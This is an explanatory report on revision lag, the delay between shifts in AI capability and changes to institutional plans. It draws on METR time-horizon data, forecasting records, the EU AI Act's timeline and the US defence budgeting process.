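# Why institutions are slow to revise their plans when AI capabilities change

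## What revision lag is and how to measure it

Governments, companies and research bodies make plans that depend on what artificial intelligence (AI) can do. A university that sets take-home essays assumes students will write them themselves, and a ministry that hires programmers assumes its software will need them. In the 2020s, AI systems have changed fast enough to overturn such assumptions while the plans still had years to run. Institutions often keep the plans anyway, sometimes for good reasons.

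Revision lag is the time between a capability shift and the point when a changed plan takes effect. A capability shift is a change in what AI systems can do that is large enough to make an assumption in an existing plan false. A plan is any standing commitment about future action, such as a strategy, a law or a budget. A framework is a plan in the form of general rules for cases that have not come up yet, such as the safety frameworks AI companies publish to explain how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models.

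The definition ties a capability shift to a particular plan. A model that drafts good contracts may invalidate an assumption in a law firm's hiring plan but doesn't affect a fishing quota. So each plan has its own revision lag, and there is no single lag for a country or an industry.

### Why some delay is built in

Technology tends to change faster than the rules and institutions that deal with it, a pattern legal and policy scholars call the pacing problem. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper about robots and other machines that combine AI with a physical body, takes the term from a 2011 chapter by the legal scholar Gary Marchant. In the *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), which the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, compiled from expert discussions, Lan Xue of Tsinghua University calls the pacing problem probably the greatest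 challenge to effective governance. In the same report, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, complains that an international standard on AI risk management took four to five years to develop. The ITU also treats the slow progress of safety research as a separate pacing problem. This limits how quickly institutions can make some revisions, because they cannot adopt safeguards that do not exist yet.

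Acting sooner involves a trade-off, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In Liu's summary of Collingridge's dilemma, a technology is easiest to shape before anyone fully knows its consequences, but by the time they are visible, it has become deeply embedded and is harder to control. An institution that acts early therefore risks regulating the wrong thing.

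Two expert bodies have restated the difficulty for AI as an "evidence dilemma". A scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established in 2025 notes in its first report, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), that policymakers need evidence to decide well, but that the moment for deciding may have passed by the time they have it. The other body's *International AI Safety Report* describes both this danger and the opposite one, that measures a government introduces before there is clear evidence of a risk may prove ineffective.

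UNRIC's *AI explained*, a plain-language version from the UN's regional information centre, shifts the emphasis slightly, to the risk that the technology will have moved on by the time enough data exists. A decision can then come in good time and still rest on findings about systems that nobody uses any more. This can happen quickly. In July 2026 the panel's own report cited a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months, and by November a newer estimate was under four months. The panel nonetheless considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and points to harder tests, better methods for looking inside models, and monitoring of systems after release.

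These arguments establish that some delay is unavoidable, but not how much of a particular institution's delay is. To find that out, the institution has to break its delay into parts.

### The five steps of a revision

A revision has five steps. Someone has to observe the capability shift, judge whether it breaks an assumption in the plan, decide on a new plan, move money and people, and put the new plan into force.

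A hypothetical pensions agency is rewriting its old payment software. Its four-year plan assumes that AI tools can finish coding tasks that take a programmer an hour but not tasks that take a day, so the agency has hired sixty contract programmers. In March, a company releases a model that can finish the day-long tasks. The agency then revises its plan in the following steps.

| Step | What ends it | When | Delay |
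|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Technical staff report the model to management | July | 4 months |
| Judge | Staff finish trying it on the agency's own code | September | 2 months |
| Decide | The board meets and adopts a smaller programme | December | 3 months |
| Move resources | The new budget year opens | April | 4 months |
| Put into force | New contracts and working rules take effect | June | 2 months |

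The total lag is the sum of the delays, here 15 months. If steps overlap, each one counts only for the time it adds after the previous one has ended. Nobody at the agency was lazy or stubborn. The agency spent seven of the 15 months waiting for a board meeting and a budget year, and only two finding out whether the model worked. Doubling the testing staff to halve the testing time would save one month.

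It matters too which step is delayed. Delay in the first step keeps an institution unaware of a change for longer, while delay in the last three makes its evidence older by the time it acts. The agency's staff finished their tests in September and the new plan took effect the following June, so the plan was based on evidence that was already nine months old. The agency may therefore need a second revision as soon as it has finished the first.

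### Where the clock starts and stops

Measuring the lag in a real case requires a start date and an end date, and both are open to dispute. The start could be the day a system first had the ability, the day its maker released the system, or the day someone outside the company demonstrated the ability. These dates can be months apart, partly because capabilities are hard to measure. For an institution without access to unreleased models, the release date is usually the fairest choice.

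The end date is easier to abuse, because institutions tend to announce changes well before they make them. Liu counts a response as substantive only if it alters a duty that the authorities can enforce, starts an official review by a regulator or competition authority, starts a funded adjustment scheme, or gets tangible help to those affected. A public statement or an early consultation does not count by itself. The definition of revision lag sets an even stricter test, since a formal review may run for a year and leave the plan unchanged. The agency could have publicized its board's vote in December, but the lag lasted until June because the sixty contracts ran until then.

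Liu also divides the delay differently, into three lags that each have a question attached:

- Observational lag: how long does it take before deployment of the technology, and its effects on people's tasks, become reliably visible?
- Institutional lag: once someone has verified the signal, how long do institutions take to start a substantive response?
- Distributive lag: how long does it take for support to reach the workers or regions that the change has hurt?

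The first two roughly correspond to the steps from observing to deciding. The third has no counterpart in the agency's table. It concerns the people outside the institution, and it can continue after a new plan formally takes effect.

Liu's warehouse example shows why the first lag can be long even when nobody is hiding anything. Mobile robots take over carrying goods while workers continue to pick, pack and handle exceptions. Everyone still has a job, so employment statistics do not show the change in the work. Robot density statistics count machines per 10,000 manufacturing employees, not the tasks those machines have taken over. Liu therefore wants any measure of time to come with a measure of coverage. A ministry that reacts within weeks to every deployment it hears about may still lag badly if it hears about only a tenth of all deployments.

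The three lags often follow one another, because poor visibility weakens the response and a weak response worsens the outcome for workers. Liu does not claim that they must. Support can arrive late even where deployment was well known from the start. Liu proposes a way to measure the lags but reports no measurements. Liu acknowledges that data on general-purpose robots in use are still thin, and the argument is about the future. The definitions seem to carry over well to other kinds of AI, but they are not evidence of how long governments actually take.

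### What a constant lag costs when progress speeds up

An institution that still takes a year to revise its plans, as it did in 2022, has fallen behind, because AI capabilities now change more in a year than they did then. It may feel that it has held steady because its revision time is the same.

The most convenient measure of AI capability is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes with a 50 percent success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays experienced professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks, fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length, and finds the length at which that chance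 is 50 percent. The time horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works, which is usually several times less than a human would take.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) gives a longer doubling time, about seven months, for 2019 to 2025.

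If the horizon doubles every *d* months and the lag is *L* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*L/d*) before the new plan takes effect.

| Lag | Growth if *d* = 7 months | Growth if *d* = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | about 3 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | about 10 times |
| 15 months (the pensions agency) | 4.4 times | about 18 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | about 100 times |

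METR estimated the doubling times. The multiples are calculated from them and hold only if the pace stays the same for the whole lag. The multiple grows exponentially with the lag, so at the newer pace, a second year of waiting turns a tenfold change into a hundredfold one. To face no more change than it did during a 12-month lag under the old doubling time, an institution would now have to finish revising its plans in about six months.

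*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that growth had risen from roughly threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, and forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure also works out at tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites a METR study of the AI company Anthropic that also suggests acceleration. The study estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times.

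The doubling time looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long the human testers really needed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Even so, a 10 percent error in *d* would put the one-year multiple anywhere between 8 and 13. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A constant error cancels out when measuring growth, but it matters to a plan with a fixed threshold, such as the pensions agency's "not a day's work". At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so the agency's date for crossing its threshold could be off by that much in either direction.

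### Task length as a proxy

Task length is only a stand-in for whatever a given plan depends on. METR acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained, have clear criteria that a computer can check, and suit a newcomer with little background knowledge. Most jobs are messier, and models did substantially worse when METR scored their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different absolute levels.

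The difficulty of multiplying a time horizon by a given factor also depends on where the horizon starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty for AI and the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

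It is less clear how far the trend extends beyond software. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have focused their training. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. AI progress has challenged plans that assume humans must write the code much more than plans that assume humans must choose research directions.

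The sharpest criticism comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), in which the writer Ramez Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. For tasks that the AI completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work, which is therefore about 12 minutes. Some of the gap may arise because Naam converted the 26.7 hours from a different index of capability, and the comparison does not challenge METR's measurements on its own tasks. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that holds up, the right *d* for a plan about everyday work is well above 3.6 months, and a year's delay matters correspondingly less.

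### Plans that should stay as they are

When a new AI ability does not affect a plan's assumptions, the institution is right to leave the plan alone, and this does not count as lag, however old the plan is. If the model released in March had made convincing video instead of software, the pensions agency would have had nothing to revise.

The harder case is a model that seems to break an assumption but turns out not to. Suppose the agency's staff had found in September that the model could do a day's work on METR's tidy tasks but only fifteen minutes' work on forty-year-old payment code. The agency would have kept its programmers, and an outsider comparing its plan with the headlines would have called the agency slow. Naam's figures suggest that this could realistically happen, which is a good reason not to rush the second step. Stability also has some value, since staff and suppliers need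 to know what to expect.

To measure revision lag, an observer first has to identify what the plan assumed, then find the date when that assumption stopped being true. Institutions rarely write down the assumptions behind their plans, so the observer usually has to reconstruct them afterwards, and it is easy to do this in a way that makes the institution look foolish or wise.

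## How evidence of new capabilities arrives late

An institution that records its assumptions in advance can still struggle to tell when one of them has failed. Anthropic's safety framework of September 2023 set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company would have to add safeguards. One concern was models that could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not be sure whether they had crossed it.

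### The zone of ambiguity in biology

Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that its staff can run quickly and easily. When a model fails such tests, its maker has a good argument that the risk is low. Passing them does not prove that the risk is high, because a model may know a lot of biology and still be little help to someone at a laboratory bench. Anthropic describes itself as being in a "zone of ambiguity", where it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low but cannot argue strongly that it is high either.

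To get better evidence, Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, which involved physical laboratory work and not just questions and answers. The company says the results are still ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

That delay matters more when a trial finds no benefit. If a trial shows that a model gives people real help in the laboratory, its stronger successors very probably do too, so a late result can still serve as a warning. A finding of no benefit covers only the model tested, which its maker has already replaced, so it can't rule out that the models in use by then do help.

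When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had reached a capability threshold, it put the safeguards in place anyway, and it activated a stricter set for the relevant models in May 2025. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other developers and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty weakened the argument. An institution can choose how much proof it needs before changing its own plans, but if the new plan depends on partners, the evidence also has to convince them.

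### Why stronger models are harder to measure

The problem extends beyond biology. The title of METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes AI capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

Evidence arrives late partly because comparing models with people is expensive. METR (2026) notes in a progress report that the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took skilled humans eight hours or less. Models' time horizons have since exceeded that range. Suppose a tester wants 40 tasks and has three people try each one. If each task takes an hour, the tester pays for 120 hours of work. If each takes a 40-hour week, the tester pays for 4,800 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. When time horizons grow tenfold in a year, so does the cost of testing the most capable models with the same number of tasks and people.

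Testers can save money by estimating the human times instead of measuring them. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news account of the update, reports that most of the human times in METR's new set of tasks are estimates. The choice of method can change the results considerably. METR's original analysis used only successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed ones raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the doubling time might be wrong as well as the horizons.

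Tasks that call for judgement have no answer key, so METR's staff have to read and grade the work. This is slow, and the update therefore includes few such tasks. On the task of designing new AI evaluations, every model was "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal, although METR's staff still found none of the designs good enough to use. Models are evidently getting better at this, but nobody can work out a doubling time from a few verbal grades. An institution whose plans assume that human judgement is hard to replace will get a later and vaguer warning than one whose plans assume the same of human programmers.

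METR warns that its capacity is limited, so it may publish measurements of a new model some time after release, or not at all.

### Noticing that the pace has changed

Old measurements can also change. In January 2026 METR recalculated its horizons with a larger set of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4, a model from 2023, fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5, from 2025, rose by 55 percent. As a result, the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth from about tenfold a year to about seventeenfold. METR's new overall doubling time lies within the old confidence interval, but that interval assumes a fresh set of tasks, and the two sets overlap heavily. METR thinks the new tasks probably reflect a slightly different underlying trend. The November 2026 estimate of 3.6 months is about 110 days, almost the same as the 109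 days METR had before the recalculation.

Errors of this size can hide a change of pace for months. Suppose an observer expects horizons to double every seven months, but they are really doubling every 3.6 months, and any single measurement may be wrong by a factor of two. The true horizon takes more than seven months to reach twice the expected one, and until then the observer can reasonably attribute the gap to measurement error. Epoch AI had a similar problem when it looked for acceleration on several benchmarks. One of them had only about a year of results from before the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the analysis could easily have missed a real break in the trend.

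Surveys of experts are slower still. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The most recent large survey they could use in early 2026 dated from 2023. The median expert in that survey expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the previous year. But Sarma and colleagues also report that the wording of the question alone can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, so a planner could not be sure how much of the shift was real.

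Companies that build AI models see more of the evidence than the public does, and see it sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest outside study of one of these companies, and the source of the estimate that capabilities there were advancing at about twice their earlier pace. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the faster pace began in October 2025, about a year before the public learned of it. Even then, readers got the conclusions without much of the support for them, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It did so to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people with full access, and METR describes significant uncertainty among both its own researchers and Anthropic's.

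### How much certainty to wait for

When every piece of evidence is weak, the length of the wait depends on how sure an institution insists on being. Imagine one that sees a 10 percent chance that a capability shift has broken one of its assumptions. In odds, that is 1 to 9. It commissions a study, and the result is three times as likely if the shift has happened as if it hasn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the institution should multiply its odds by three. Each further study with the same result multiplies them by three again. If a study takes six months, its belief changes like this:

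| Studies | Months | Odds | Probability of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 6 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 12 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 18 | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| 4 | 24 | 81 to 9 | 90% |

An institution that requires 90 percent waits two years before it starts to decide on a new plan, compared with one year for an institution that acts at 50 percent.

Those waits apply when every study points the same way, which ambiguous studies seldom do. Suppose instead that a study comes out positive three times in four if the shift has happened, and one time in four if it hasn't. A positive result then triples the odds that the shift has happened, and a negative one cuts them to a third. The institution now needs two more positives than negatives to reach 50 percent, and a total of four more positives than negatives to reach 90 percent. If the shift is real, reaching 50 percent takes four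 studies on average and reaching 90 percent takes eight, which doubles the waits to two years and four years.

Acting at 50 percent produces more false alarms than acting at 90 percent. Suppose 100 plans each start with a 10 percent chance of being out of date, and ten of them are. If the institution keeps commissioning studies, it eventually revises those ten under either standard. Each of the other 90 has a 1 in 9 chance that misleading studies will ever raise the probability to 50 percent, and a 1 in 81 chance that they will raise it to 90 percent. The lower standard therefore leads to about ten needless revisions, compared with about one under the higher standard. With the lower standard, the institution makes about nine more needless revisions but responds to the ten real shifts two years sooner on average.

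Waiting for 90 percent confidence that a plan is broken makes sense if a needless revision does nine times as much harm as leaving a broken plan alone. That could be true of dismissing a whole department, which is hard to undo. It is less likely to be true of a hiring pause or a safeguard that the institution can later switch off. An institution can also take the steps that would do little harm if mistaken at 50 percent confidence, while it collects more evidence for the riskier ones.

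The same arithmetic shows why running additional quick tests would not have resolved Anthropic's difficulty. Suppose a dangerous model passes a given biology test 95 percent of the time and a harmless one passes 90 percent of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by only 1.06. If the probability of danger started at 10 percent, the model would have to pass 41 such tests in a row to raise it to 50 percent. This calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, which is not true of tests that cover the same textbook knowledge.

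### What forecasters expected and what happened

Forecasts are a useful way to check for delays in the observing and judging steps, because a forecaster can change a number without asking a board or reopening a budget. If forecasts lag too, their delay must come from the evidence or from how people read it.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. What they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

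| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
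| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters, so the typical forecaster missed by more on the first two rows. The widest miss is in the last row. The researchers answered in December 2024, and less than two years later OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

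Todd chose which forecasts to score, including some of his own, but he also reports cases in which forecasters did not underestimate AI. His forecast for AI revenue may prove too high, and he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. The big misses are mostly on benchmarks with checkable answers, where models have improved fastest.

AI 2027, the best-known forecast of fast AI progress, predicted faster progress than occurred. The scenario, published by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes AI automating its own development within about two years. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by group members Lifland and Kokotajlo, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By July, more data had moved their estimate to about 75 percent, and in October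 Todd gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. Most people would have called the scenario extreme, but it turned out to be among the more accurate forecasts.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, prompted much quicker revisions. Four days later, Mowshowitz wrote that it had moved many people towards earlier dates for advanced AI. By 18 November Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, had made what he calls a strong update in the same direction, because AI was already speeding up AI research far more than he had realised. His update depends on taking the report at face value, and readers have little choice but to do so because Anthropic withheld much of the evidence.

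### Whether slow updating was a mistake

Todd blames two errors for the forecasts he got wrong. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large as one from 10 to 20, so rapid improvement can be easy to miss while scores are low. Someone who understood this could have made better forecasts from the same data. Todd says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards, which is good evidence that at least some of the delay was avoidable.

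The first of those errors is easier to defend than the second. A one-hour horizon in March 2025 would grow in 18 months to about six hours at the old doubling time of seven months, or to 32 hours at the newer one of 3.6 months. A forecaster who couldn't tell which trend would hold might sensibly predict 14 hours, and would be wrong by a factor of more than two either way. Forecasts of maths scores, coding scores and revenue all depended on the same unknown, so they all missed in the same direction when the faster trend held. Together they are therefore weaker evidence of bias than the same number of independent misses would be.

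Cautious people could also point to the record of bold predictions. The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks prominent public claims about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five of them, and only one had come true. The failures included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would write 90 percent of code by 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the site chooses the most prominent claims. Three of the four failures also had 2025 deadlines, so they are evidence against the predicted timing more than the predicted direction. Still, an official who had seen several such claims fail had some reason to discount the next one.

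Close observers were cautious as well. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) looked back on arguments that year for very fast progress, which might have meant eight-hour time horizons by then, but models had not reached them. He estimated that horizons were doubling about every 135 days, against roughly 210 historically, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, but not much. That was a fair reading of the figures available, but five months later METR's revised doubling time for the period since 2024 was 89 days.

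Caution therefore looks reasonable for most of 2025. After that, it is much harder to defend for plans that depend on programming or mathematics, because by the end of the year models had already beaten Todd's relatively bullish forecasts for the end of 2026 on both benchmarks. For plans about everyday work, there is still good reason for caution. Even when Naam compared the same models, the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. A ministry that has automated its code testing but not its casework may be reading the evidence correctly.

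Todd follows AI closely and only had to persuade himself, yet he took about nine months, from March to the end of 2025, to correct his errors.

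## Government calendars, limited attention and revision in bursts

Unlike a forecaster, a government has to draft a new plan, put it to votes and set a date for it to start, and laws or budget calendars fix much of that timetable in advance. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, is useful for measuring this delay because nearly every step has a public date.

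### Forty-four months from ChatGPT to enforcement

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline maintained by its research service, describes three levels of risk in the proposal: unacceptable, high and limited. The level depended on what a system was for. Under the final act, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a customer-service chatbot mostly just has to make clear that it is a machine.

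This approach assumes that each system has a known purpose. A large language model can rank applicants, answer customers and do thousands of other things, so a list of purposes does not cover it. This became obvious when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, added a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

| Date | Step | Months after ChatGPT |
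|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the act | 19 before |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 0 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and the Council agree on a text | 12 |
| August 2024 | The act enters into force | 20 |
| August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models apply | 32 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines | 44 |
| August 2027 | The duties also cover models released before August 2025 | 56 |

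The revision lag was 32 months measured to the date the duties began to apply, and 44 months measured to the date the Commission could enforce them. Negotiators took 12 of the 44 months to agree, and votes, legal checks and publication took another eight. The other 24 were waiting periods that lawmakers wrote into the act to give companies and regulators time to prepare. Even if the negotiators had agreed on the day ChatGPT came out, enforcement would still have been 32 months away. At METR's older doubling time of seven months, time horizons grow about 78-fold in 44 months.

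Counting from ChatGPT's release is also generous to the EU. OpenAI had released GPT-3, an earlier language model that could already translate, summarise and answer questions, in June 2020, ten months before the Commission made its proposal. Counted from that release, enforcement took 74 months. Drafts in the Council mentioned general-purpose AI from late 2021, so some officials had evidently noticed the change, but it became a priority only after millions of people had tried the technology themselves.

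### The compute threshold

The general-purpose chapter places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", such as testing the models for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. Article 51 presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. In 2023, when negotiators settled on this number, training compute predicted a model's abilities fairly well. A company can also work out a model's training compute before training ends.

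The link between the computing used in training and a model's capability had weakened within six months of the act's entry into force. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model. Such models improve their answers by doing extra computing on each question, separate from their training.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, followed in January 2025 with R1, which roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. A common rule of thumb for training compute is six operations for every active parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a fragment of text) in the training data. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underneath R1, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

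6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is a third of the threshold, and teaching the model to reason added comparatively little. A model close to the best in the world could now fall outside the presumption.

The compute needed to reach a given level of performance also falls every year, by a factor of about three according to an Epoch AI estimate. If that pace held, an ability that took 10^25 operations to train in August 2024 would have taken about 10^24 by August 2026. The threshold still covers the largest models, but it is an increasingly poor guide to what smaller ones can do.

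Lawmakers expected something like this and gave the Commission quicker tools than a new law. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. It can also designate a single model below the threshold, for instance after an alert from the act's panel of independent scientists. It must review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. Much of the technical detail is in a code of practice that companies can sign, and experts can rewrite the code without a vote in Parliament. So even when the threshold is out of date, the Commission can still apply the extra duties to a dangerous model, provided that someone notices the model.

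### How the EU moved its own deadlines

Most companies with high-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026. They were counting on harmonised standards, technical specifications that companies can follow to be presumed compliant. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to write these by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a new one of August 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the first standard came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and the others were still in development.

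In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that would postpone the high-risk rules. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council of the EU (2026) gave its approval on 29 June. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

| Rules | Old date | New date | Delay |
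|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 | 4 months |

A company that sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Postponing the date therefore also increases the number of systems exempt from the rules.

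The omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, while the original act took 39 under the same legislative procedure. The omnibus was a much smaller text, but it also had a deadline that every negotiator knew about.

The Commission first proposed to start the high-risk rules once it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, or by fixed dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council kept only the dates. Companies now know when they have to comply, but the rules will start in December 2027 whether the standards arrive early or are still missing.

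One amendment tightened the act by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. An app called DeepNude could already turn photographs of clothed women into fake nudes in 2019, but the act of 2024 did not ban such apps. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, made sexualised images of real women on a huge scale. The Commission's proposal from the previous November had contained no ban, but the amended act had one by July. The ban takes effect more than seven years after DeepNude appeared and about 11 months after the Grok scandal.

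The compute threshold got no such attention. The European Parliament and Council did not mention it in any of the 47 recitals that set out their reasons, although they could reasonably have left the threshold to the Commission.

### Defence budgets fixed before the money arrives

Budgets have calendars of their own. The US Department of Defense sets its budget through a process called planning, programming, budgeting and execution (PPBE), which dates from 1961. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, describes it as "calendar-driven" and puts its start more than two years before the year in which the department spends the money. On the usual timetable, the budget for fiscal year 2027 goes through these steps:

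| When | Step |
|---|---|
| Before October 2024 | Planners start to set priorities |
| During 2025 | The armed services write five-year spending plans, and senior officials review them |
| December 2025 | The department sends its request to the White House budget office |
| February 2026 | The president sends the budget to Congress |
| October 2026 | The fiscal year begins |
| September 2027 | The fiscal year ends |

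When the planners started work, the longest time horizon METR had measured was under an hour. By the start of the fiscal year it was about a day, on a harder set of tasks. The department settles its budget request about ten months before it can spend the money, and at METR's latest doubling time, horizons grow sevenfold in ten months. Congress can still change the request, but it starts from one based on the previous year's technology.

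Congress worried about this and set up a commission on reforming the process. Its chairs, Hale and Lord (2024), report in *The Final Recommendations and Report* that a budget takes two years or more to build and pass, with spending spread over the next one to ten years. In the commission's more than 400 interviews, one of the most consistent complaints was that the process lacks agility. One official said that its slowness makes it hard even to upgrade an existing product.

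Part of the problem is that the services typically write their budgets before the department has finished the strategy documents that should guide them. The central analysis offices also lack the staff and tools to examine every major question, so difficult issues often reach senior leaders late, when few options remain.

Congress adds to the delay when it passes budgets late. Until a budget passes, stopgap laws called continuing resolutions fund existing programmes and generally forbid new ones. If a budget is five months late, a new AI project starts at least five months late, while the programme it was supposed to replace keeps receiving money. Operating funds also expire at the end of the year, which encourages managers to spend what is left on lower priorities.

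Hale and Lord presented 28 recommendations. The first was to replace PPBE with a new system that merges two of the main budget documents into one and gives the services their guidance earlier. Others would make it easier to move money during the year. The commission wanted to keep some of the features that make the old process slow, because they force officials to look at costs over several years, give many groups a hearing and let Congress supervise spending. The commission had spent two years on research, and Hale told reporters that the reform could take up to five more, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

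### Buying AI without enough experts

Once an agency has its money, it still has to choose a product and sign a contract. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed officials at five agencies and examined 13 AI purchases. The purchases do not represent the whole government, but officials at all five agencies described the same obstacles.

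They were all short of technical experts. Officials buying a system to speed up decisions at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) struggled to write criteria for comparing suppliers. A government cybersecurity team reported that a shortage of data scientists had caused delays. An agency in this position may know that a much better model has come out and still be unable to tell whether it should change its plans.

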